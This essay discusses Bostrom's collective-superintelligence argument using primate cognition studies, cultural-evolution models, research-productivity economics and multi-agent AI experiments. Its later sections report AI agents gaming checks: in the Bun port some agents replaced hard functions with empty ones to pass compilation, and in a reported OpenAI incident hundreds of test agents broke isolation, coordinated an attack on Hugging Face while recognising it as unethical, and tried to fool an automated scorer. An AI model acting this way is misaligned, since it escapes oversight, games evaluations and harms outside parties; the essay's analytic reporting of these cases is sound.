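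Bostrom had already offered some evidence for the importance of individual brains in chapter 3, where he writes that many distinctly human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers (p. 57). Ants live in large, well-ordered societies without developing those abilities. He concludes that much of human achievement depends on features of the human brain. The ants show that social organization is not enough by itself. The hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence, as Bostrom recognizes in an endnote. A band may speak a language that a much larger community developed and use tools that others invented before the band became isolated. Even a band that had always been isolated would inherit the work of its ancestors. One would need to test people who had absorbed very little culture to separate its effects from those of the brain.

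### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) came as close to this as possible without raising children outside society. The researchers gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care center in Africa and Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with people. The children had been talking for about a year but had no schooling. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks.

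The researchers compared two explanations of human ability. If people simply have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. If people have evolved special skills for learning from others, children should do much better than apes on social tasks and about the same on physical ones. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantity and cause. The social tasks tested learning from a demonstration, communication, and understanding what others see or intend.

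| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to show where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |
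| Understanding what someone tried but failed to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Children and chimpanzees scored equally on the physical tasks overall, but children scored about twice as high as either ape on the social tasks. The social average gives equal weight to social learning, communication and understanding of other minds, so social learning, or learning from a demonstration, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Grace's objection would predict a gap in this skill, since culture cannot build up among animals that rarely copy a solution they have just watched.

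Herrmann and colleagues mention another interpretation, that people may be especially good at understanding hidden causes, including the intentions of others. This talent would be broader than social skill but narrower than general intelligence. Their evidence is that the children also did better on the physical tasks that required them to infer a cause before acting, such as locating a reward by its noise.

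One difficulty is that people designed the tests and demonstrated the solutions, so the apes had to learn from another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks gave no sign that using an ape instead of a human made a significant difference. The tests may also be too coarse to detect general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found, to their surprise, that the monkeys did largely as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) extended the comparison to birds. If animals with much smaller brains match chimpanzees on these tasks, a tie between chimpanzees and children on the physical tasks is weaker evidence that their general abilities are equal.

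Age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains were still developing. Herrmann and colleagues believe that early social skills act as a "bootstrap," letting children absorb the knowledge from which their other abilities grow. But general ability may also grow faster in children than in chimpanzees after the age of two. Testing older children wouldn't easily settle this, because by then they have learned counting, drawing and much else from adults. The study is strong evidence that learning from others develops early and separately, but weaker evidence that nothing else sets human brains apart.

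### Lost tools in Tasmania

If culture made people powerful, the number of people who share it might matter as much as the quality of their brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed this in 2004 to explain events in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the account he drew on, the islanders' technology slowly declined until Europeans arrived. They gave up bone tools, for example. Henrich thought there were too few Tasmanians to keep the more difficult skills alive, not that they had become less intelligent.

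In his model, each young person tries to copy the most skilled member of the older generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but luck and talent make a few of them better. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + b(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people learning from one another, α is how far the most typical copy falls short of the original, and b is how much the copies vary. A large population is more likely to include someone who equals or surpasses the master, and the next generation can learn from that person. Skill declines when N is below e^(α/b − 0.577). If α is eight times b, about 1,700 learners are enough to preserve the skill. If it is nine times b, preserving the skill takes about 4,500. A small population can thus keep its easy crafts and lose its hard ones, although every member is as intelligent as before.

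In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this explanation. In most small societies that anthropologists have studied, children learn mainly from their parents at first and seldom seek out the best practitioner. The link between population and skill disappeared when Vaesen and colleagues made learners in the model copy only a parent of the same sex, and also when learners copied whatever most people did. The model also treats skill as fixed once learned, but people who practice more get better, so a shrinking group could make up for the loss of its best teachers by training harder.

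Henrich also assumes that a group whose skill falls will switch to a simpler technology. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a people who catch 100 fish a day with nets until disease kills some of them and the survivors can catch only 90. The survivors might switch to hand lines, but with fewer people to feed, they could also keep using nets and live on the smaller catch, or trade for other food.

The archaeological evidence also conflicts with the model. According to a review described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things after their isolation, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Leiden University's summary of work by Vaesen and colleagues, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), also reports that the Tasmanian record is inconsistent with the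 models.

The dispute is partly about what "complex" means. Henrich defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which is based on how much an object's parts depend on one another. They found that population had a much smaller effect. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that anthropologists have found small populations that maintain highly complex technologies, though Henrich has replied to that evidence.

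This argument matters for Bostrom because, in an endnote to chapter 3, he reports the claim that denser populations triggered the great expansion of human culture in the Upper Paleolithic. He attributes it to Powell and colleagues (2009), who adapted Henrich's model. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Vaesen found that Henrich's model largely held under more cautious assumptions, but the adapted version did not. Four years later, Vaesen and his coauthors rejected both models.

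Larger numbers may still help in some cases, despite these results. In a simulation of African hunter-gatherers over 120,000 years, *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) found more complex culture where there were more people. The correlation was stronger when groups were better connected, rising from 0.27 when they seldom adopted ideas from far away to 0.47 when they often did. These figures show only what follows from the rules that the simulation's makers chose.

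In the 2019 experiment, having more builders to learn from hindered improvement. Successive generations of participants built paper planes, and each participant could see planes by one, two or four earlier builders. Those who saw more builders' work saw a greater variety of planes, including better ones, but the planes improved over the generations only when participants saw a single builder's work. The researchers suspect that the extra planes overloaded the participants' working memory. A mind with a larger working memory might have benefited from them, so the value of a large culture may depend on how much each member can take in.

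### A million Earths' worth of people

On page 56 Bostrom asks the reader to imagine MegaEarth, which has a million times Earth's population but the same communication and coordination technologies. If at least one genius like Newton or Einstein is born for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, along with vast numbers of slightly lesser talents. New ideas and technologies would appear "at a furious pace." Bostrom concludes that MegaEarth's civilization would be a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. He admits in an endnote that a planet able to support seven quadrillion people would collapse under its own gravity unless it were hollow or made of very light material, and asks the reader to set this aside.

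Bostrom supports the idea with history. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. On that basis alone, he suggests, humanity today might approach superintelligence by Pleistocene standards (p. 55). Spoken language, and perhaps writing, cities and printing, may each have provided another boost of that size. But population grew along with all these inventions, so we can't tell from history what population growth would have achieved without them.

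The example is useful because it keeps the quality of the brains and the means of coordination constant. No one on MegaEarth is smarter than the smartest people here, and its journals, firms and governments work as ours do. If MegaEarth is a superintelligence, the size of its population is the only reason.

A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* denied that a larger population would have this effect. Europe in 1700 had under 200 million people and only a tiny fraction of today's number of intellectuals, but it had Newton. There may now be a thousand or ten thousand times as many trained composers as in the 18th century, but we do not have a thousand Mozarts. The participant had also counted important advances in four published lists and estimated that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably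 rose by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed, and the participant concluded that, to a first approximation, adding scientists now achieves nothing.

The examples of Newton and Mozart prove little, as another participant noticed, because people remember those times and places for their geniuses. The count is stronger evidence, although its author had not published it. But lists of important advances probably include a similar number for every period, since a historian describing the 20th century will not print ten thousand times as many entries as for the 18th. Even if the count is right, it has two possible explanations, with different consequences for MegaEarth.

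### More researchers and harder discoveries

Economists who study growth separate these explanations in an equation:

g = θN^λ A^(−β)

Here g is the rate at which technology improves, N is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how the rate of progress changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, perhaps because different teams make the same discovery or don't hear about one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower proportional progress.

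With a million times more researchers, the initial rate of progress is a million times higher if λ is 1. MegaEarth would then make a year of Earth's progress in about half a minute. If λ is 0.5, the rate is a thousand times higher, and a year's progress takes almost nine hours. If λ is 0.1, the rate only quadruples. These figures overstate the speedup in one respect, because an experiment that takes six months on Earth would still take six months on MegaEarth.

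The participant who counted advances thinks λ is close to zero. Scientists have limited time to read, so as a field grows, each sees a smaller share of its papers, and most citations go to a few well-known authors. This problem would be far worse on MegaEarth, where researchers would publish about a million times as many papers as ours do, but each could read no more than a scientist here.

Others in the discussion, including a physicist who had worked on graphene, thought that β was large, because earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The earliest experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a piece of it with a few wires attached, and they won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required several perfectly clean layers stacked in exact positions. The physicist also asked whether anyone really believes that science could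 shrink to its size in 1700 without slowing down, which would follow if extra scientists contributed nothing.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep technology advancing. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In the United States this number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster, and they calculate that output per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of 41. Research has also become less productive in computing, where doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

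If λ is 1, their figures imply a β of about 3.1 for the American economy as a whole. If λ is 0.5, wasted effort explains part of the decline, and the same figures imply a β of about 1.8. We cannot tell from the historical record which value of λ is right, because the number of researchers and the level of technology rose together. The table applies both pairs of values to MegaEarth, assuming that technology on Earth now improves by 2% a year and that neither planet adds researchers after the start.

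| Technology relative to its starting level | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, λ = 1, β = 3.1 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| MegaEarth, λ = 1, β = 3.1 | 35 | 74 | 155 |
| Earth, λ = 0.5, β = 1.8 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| MegaEarth, λ = 0.5, β = 1.8 | 7 | 26 | 95 |

On either assumption, MegaEarth makes enormous progress at first and then slows down sharply. After that, its rate of progress is close to 1/(βt), where t is the time since the start, regardless of the number of researchers. With β at 3.1, MegaEarth's technology improves by about 3% a year after ten years and by 0.3% a year after a century, which is hardly faster than Earth's by then. The extra people give MegaEarth a large and permanent lead, but it would need to keep adding researchers to continue progressing quickly.

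A civilization with 35 or even seven times our technology after a year would probably meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, so his conclusion about MegaEarth is plausible if λ is anywhere near the values in the table. But nobody has measured λ for an increase of this size. Bloom and colleagues studied a 23-fold rise in research effort over several decades, during which universities, journals and companies had time to adapt. MegaEarth's increase is over 40,000 times as large, and Bostrom stipulates that its means of coordination are no better than ours.

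The evidence on computer chips also affects Bostrom's second example of his growth equation, because that example assumes roughly constant human effort. The effort spent on chips had risen 18-fold, so they had not become easier to improve as quickly as he supposed. This correction matters less than one might expect, because Bloom and colleagues put β for chip density at only about 0.2. If a system's capability counts as research effort, as Bostrom assumes, its growth still becomes infinite in finite time whenever λ is greater than β. With the economy's β of 3.1, however, the same feedback produces growth that keeps slowing down. The equation can therefore predict an explosion in one technology but not in the whole economy.

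### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

MegaEarth would benefit from its larger population only if its people could combine their work. Psychologists have studied this on a much smaller scale by asking whether some groups, like some people, are better than others at tasks in general. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor, accounts for much of that correlation.

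Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for an equivalent in groups. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores, similar to the figure for individuals. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The group factor correlated with the result at 0.52, while the members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

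In their second study, of 152 groups, they looked at what makes a group score well. Members' average intelligence again correlated only weakly with the group's score (0.15). Groups scored higher when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Squaring each correlation gives the share of the differences in group scores that the factor accounts for by itself, which is about 2% for average intelligence and 17% for uneven talking.

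Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-analyzed the data from this research and were not convinced. They found that a general factor explained little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks. They also showed by simulation that such a factor could appear where none existed. If a few groups make no effort, they will do badly at everything, and their low scores will make all the tasks seem related, so the group factor would partly measure which groups were not trying.

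Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and got nearly the opposite result. Members' individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences in group scores. Neither taking turns to speak nor the number of women in the group made a difference, though Woolley and colleagues had found that having more women was an advantage.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a robust group factor that also predicted performance on tasks outside the original set. How members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. This is by far the largest body of evidence, and it outweighs the three studies by Bates and Gupta, though Woolley helped assemble it. Groups probably differ in a general ability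 to work together, but Credé and Howardson's criticism is a good reason to doubt that this ability is as strong or as uniform as the general factor in individuals.

The best estimates of how much members' ability contributes to a group's performance range from about 2% to about 80%, and no single figure would be right for every group. Each percentage is the share of the differences among one study's groups that ability explains. That share is larger when ability varies widely. If all the members have similar ability, ability cannot explain why one group does better than another, even if every group depends on it heavily. For example, a group whose members know no mathematics will fail to prove a theorem, however well they listen to one another.

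None of these studies can supply a value for λ, because results from groups of two to five people are almost no evidence of what happens when a population grows a millionfold. The studies are more informative about Bostrom's copy clan. Identical programs have identical ability, so if one clan outperformed another of the same size running the same program, the difference would have to come mainly from how the copies were organized.

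## Groups of AI agents, and whether numbers replace speed or quality

Bostrom expects copies of a program to cooperate easily because they share one goal and can pool what they learn. Researchers can now check part of this with AI agents, programs built on large language models that carry out tasks in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. How much a group gains also depends on the task, since some jobs leave nothing for a second worker to do. A formula from computer engineering gives an upper limit on the gain.

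### When more workers finish sooner

The formula is Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of workers, p is the share of the job that they can do in parallel, and S is how many times faster they finish than one worker would. The rest of the job, 1 − p, takes the same time however many workers there are. If workers can do 95% of a job in parallel, a million of them finish at most 20 times faster than one, because the sequential 5% alone takes a twentieth of the original time. One worker sped up 1,000 times finishes the whole job in a thousandth of the original time.

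| Parallel share of the job | Speedup with 10 workers | With 1,000 workers | With a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Even when 99.9% of the job is parallel, the million workers finish slightly later than the single fast one. This fits Bostrom's remark that a speed superintelligence would excel at long sequences of steps. It fits less well with his claim on page 72 that collective intelligence grows with the number of copies. Whether that claim holds depends on what we measure. A million workers with a million unrelated jobs finish them all in the time one of them needs for one job, while the fast worker would take 1,000 times as long. Adding workers can therefore keep raising total output after it has stopped reducing the time needed for any single hard result.

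Speed replaces numbers more easily than the reverse. A worker who is 1,000 times faster can do the shares of 1,000 colleagues one after another, without having to explain its findings to anyone. The exceptions are jobs that require being in many places at once or waiting for something outside the worker's control. If 5% of the original time is spent waiting for a chemical reaction or a customer's reply, even an infinitely fast thinker finishes the job only 20 times faster.

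Amdahl's law assumes that coordination takes no time. If each of n workers instead adds a small overhead, c, measured as a fraction of the time one worker would need for the whole job, the speedup is 1/((1 − p) + p/n + cn), which rises to a peak and then falls as n grows. When 95% of the work can be split among workers (p = 0.95) and c is 0.001, the best group has about 31 workers and finishes about nine times as fast as one worker, while a group of 1,000 is slower than one worker. The claim that copies cooperate with little overhead means that c is tiny for machines, which experiments can test.

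### Single agents against groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the most careful comparison so far of single agents and groups. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working either as a single agent or as a group organized in one of four ways. They ran all the combinations of model, task set and organization that they could, 260 in total.

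In an independent group, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. A centralized group had a coordinator that divided the work and checked the results. Members of a decentralized group debated until they agreed, and a hybrid group had both a coordinator and some direct messages between members. Kim and colleagues kept the instructions, tools and total computation the same throughout, so each agent in a group had less computation than an agent working alone.

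| Share of tasks solved | Single agent | Independent group | Centralized group | Decentralized group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Performance rose 81% for centralized groups in finance and fell 70% for independent groups in planning. The average change across all the tasks and all four kinds of group was a loss of 0.3%, which is a poor guide to how a group will do on any particular job.

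Kim and colleagues looked at the records of individual runs to explain the contrast. An analyst's question about a merger divides easily among agents: one can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. A single agent went through these sources one after another and covered each less thoroughly. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall from blocks of stone in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A group assigned one member to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every member could see both immediately, so only the third member did anything necessary. The two sets of tasks scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), so difficulty does not explain the difference.

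Amdahl's law predicts that a group will do no better than a single agent on a purely sequential task, but the groups did worse because they had to use part of a fixed budget to communicate. Centralized groups took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, and hybrid groups took six times as many. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one continuous record, whereas the members of a group have to compress what they know into messages.

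This result counts against the idea that agents can coordinate with little overhead, because conflicting interests could not have caused it. The agents mostly ran on the same model and were all trying to solve the same task, yet dividing the work still added a lot of overhead. The result counts much less against Bostrom's claim about adding hardware, because his extra copies come with extra computers, while Kim and colleagues divided the same computation among more agents. With extra computers, a sensibly organized group could do at least as well as a single agent by letting one member do the planning while the others stayed idle.

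The independent groups were also at an unusual disadvantage because the program that joined their answers did not compare them or take a vote. A correct answer therefore had no better chance of surviving than a wrong one. The same agents might have done considerably better with a way to recognize correct answers.

Groups helped less on tasks where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. Predictions based on this threshold were correct for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task they used as a further check. But the term for this effect in their statistical model is no longer reliably different from zero once they account for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. The office tasks are also an exception, since decentralized groups outperformed a single agent that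 already solved 63% of them. Part of the effect arises because an agent that usually succeeds leaves little room for improvement.

If the 45% threshold is real, better models will make groups less useful on today's tasks. The study's best models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably cross the threshold on some of those tasks. But better models will also make harder tasks worth attempting, and a single agent may again fall below 45% on those.

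### How large a group, and how errors spread

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of some groups, up to nine agents. Groups using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralized groups gained little beyond five agents, and decentralized groups reached their best result with fewer agents than the weaker model needed. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. By their fitted formula, a group of ten would need about 157 turns for work that takes a single agent seven. The formula can't be extrapolated to a million agents, but over this range c is far from negligible.

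*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar optimum for agents that build web applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book about software projects, in which he observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Agents used the fewest tokens each, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, in groups of about eight. Larger groups used more tokens both per agent and in total. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the work, so a group of 20 might still be worth using if it built a better application.

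Kim and colleagues estimated the extra computation caused by errors passing between agents at a factor of 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for centralized ones, compared with a single agent. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, so the larger figures describe wasted effort rather than more failures. In their statistical model, they found no clear separate effect of this error factor on success. A coordinator does seem to catch some mistakes, since agents in centralized groups forgot earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent groups.

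Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified the reasons groups of agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems for running such groups and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the proportions from an analysis of over 200 records. Problems with how people had specified the task or the agents' roles made up 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents 37%, and inadequate checking of results 21%.

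A shared goal would prevent only some of the 37% of failures, since these include communication breakdowns as well as conflicting objectives. Bostrom's answer to bureaucracy and selfish employees therefore does not address most of the causes on the list. Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models would not be enough, because an organization of capable members can still fail if it is badly structured. But their percentages are only the share of failures due to each cause. A single agent can also misread an ambiguous instruction or neglect to check its work, so some of these failures would have occurred with one agent working alone.

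*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how such failures happen in groups of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents criticized one another's estimates until a minority that had been right gave way to the majority. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third group settled on a figure midway between its members' views. None of these failures required a conflict of interest. Because these are case studies, they can't be used to estimate how common each problem is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has the same limitation, because it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

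In a small test on web searches, Kim and colleagues found little sign that mixing different models helps a group avoid mistakes that identical copies would share. Mixed groups with a coordinator solved 12.6 percentage points fewer tasks than groups made up only of the stronger model, while mixed groups without a coordinator solved 2 points more. Replacing a strong member with a weaker one lowered performance more than variety raised it.

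### Porting Bun to Rust

The agents in these experiments had small budgets and short tasks. A much larger job in May 2026 went considerably better. Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the translation would have taken a small team of engineers a year. It took him 11 days with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.

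Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and saved the results as a guide for all the agents. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, which are procedures that many agents repeat on different parts of the program. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute.

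For each part, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. All four were copies of the same model. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They found serious errors in code that looked plausible and had compiled. In one case, the new code released memory that another part of the program was still using and would later release again. Copies of the same model can therefore notice one another's mistakes if they start from different information. Sumner gives no figure for how many errors the reviewers missed.

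Coordinating the agents took work even here. Within about two minutes of starting the full translation, agents sharing the same files began undoing one another's changes. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands responsible and divide the agents among four separate copies of the code. Another time, one agent's slow search held up reading and writing on the shared disk for minutes. When the goal was to make every part compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones, and Sumner had to change the instructions again. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output for such problems and correcting the procedure.

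The work suited a group because Bun already existed in Zig. Each original file showed what its translation should do, and the Rust compiler produced a list of errors, about 16,000 at one stage, that agents could divide among themselves. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests applied to both versions. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. By May 14 the new version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Sumner tried.

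Circular dependencies between parts of the program were harder. Agents could not fix them file by file, so Sumner ran one workflow to decide where the code belonged and another to move it. This is a mild version of the interdependence that Bostrom associates with quality, and planning was enough to resolve it.

Anthropic has since put the translated Bun into Claude Code, its programming assistant. Sumner says that versions released from June 17 onward contain it and that hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his own installation and found the number of a Bun version that its developers had not yet released to the public, which supports Sumner's account.

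The port is good evidence that dozens of copies can do a large, divisible job under one supervisor. It shows little about the effect of numbers alone, because it was compared with an estimate for human engineers, and each agent also writes much faster than a person does. To separate the effect of numbers from that of speed, someone would have to repeat the job with a different number of agents, such as one or 640.

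### Cooperation without instruction

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI organized themselves on a larger scale than Sumner's, though nobody had asked them to. They were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate. A large number then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the research organization METR and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and the records of about 1,300 runs. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read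 it. They say these agents were often unreliable, so many of their figures are approximate.

| Agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Started by OpenAI in these tests | Tens of thousands |
| Communicated on the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 |
| Share of those 533 that quickly joined | Over 90% |

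Most of the agents never used the board. About 500 of those that did took no part in the attack, but they can't all be counted as refusals, because runs began and ended at different times and some agents had probably stopped before the attack started. Among those already active by then, fewer than one in ten stayed out. At least one agent declined because it judged the activity malicious. Many that joined had also recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assigned task. METR attributes their decision to join to a belief that the research would be useful and a general inclination to help their peers.

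The agents shared an aim, in a sense. Each had its own task, but many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, so the agents given those tasks had a common reason to look for a general way to deceive the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Unlike the members of a copy clan, the agents ran on more than one model, and their similar goals came from similar circumstances.

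The agents soon developed a division of labor. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that originated with the coordinator, sometimes through intermediaries. Agents agreed on words for reserving a shared resource or telling others to stop. But they still duplicated one another's work, and cooperation sometimes turned into conflict.

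Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Others sought out agents that had little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Some of these experiments could end the run of the agent that performed them. A single agent with only one run could not have learned much from those, however fast it thought, because it could not observe what happened after its run ended. A group can lose a member and still use the result, which is an advantage of numbers that speed cannot replace.

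METR's investigators judge that the group reached several milestones that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even over long runs. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation helped and how much was a distraction. During the period studied, the agents did not find the general method they were looking for.

They may not have needed one. Within hours, the agents could produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would examine how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check in place, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around an obstacle that did not exist. They had taken the idea of a check from a published description of the test, and they spread the mistake by sharing information. Any copy clan that pools its beliefs every hour runs this risk. More members would have helped only if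 some of them had tested the assumption.

The incident shows that several hundred language-model agents can form a working organization without a human manager. It supports Bostrom's view of machine cooperation more strongly than any of the controlled comparisons, where groups had at most nine members and a structure chosen in advance. But it includes no comparison with other ways of using the same computation, so it cannot show how efficient such an organization is.

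### Open problems in mathematics

Sumner's agents could tell whether they were making progress, and nobody doubted that the job was possible. Bostrom suspects that some other problems require a better mind, and that no number of ordinary minds could solve them. Unsolved mathematical problems are natural candidates.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. The research organization Epoch AI built a test from 68 conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). It had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

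Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while the other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Two successes against none would normally be weak evidence of a difference, but Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, often spending more money on each. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

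| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its completed attempts, while the other models failed in all eight of theirs. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference on these two conjectures. Astra also had no advantage in the amount of text it could produce, since its prices were about twice those of GPT-5.6 Sol and $300 bought roughly half as many tokens. The difference looks like one of quality, though the higher price may partly reflect more computation per token.

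Repetition made the difference for problems 548 and 571. If each attempt has a chance q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With q at one-third, ten attempts have a 98% chance of producing a proof. The copies don't need to discuss anything, because the proof checker identifies the one that succeeded. The independent groups in Kim and colleagues' study had no equivalent checker. Repeated attempts also explored different ideas to some extent. On a first look, Bloom thought the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126, while both disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

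Epoch AI completed two to five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, which make up most of the list, and none of these 172 attempts produced a solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test of Astra. With so few attempts at each problem, we cannot tell whether the remaining problems need a better model or whether each attempt has a small chance of success. If the chance were 1% for every one of the 56 conjectures, there would be an 18% probability of 172 failures in a row, yet a thousand independent attempts at any one conjecture would almost certainly solve it.

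Epoch AI also did not report giving the weaker models the extra attempts that it gave Astra. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol try problem 74 several hundred times would directly test whether numbers can replace quality. If it succeeded, its copies would have made up for the difference between the two models, at a price one could calculate. If it kept failing, Bostrom's suspicion would be much better supported.

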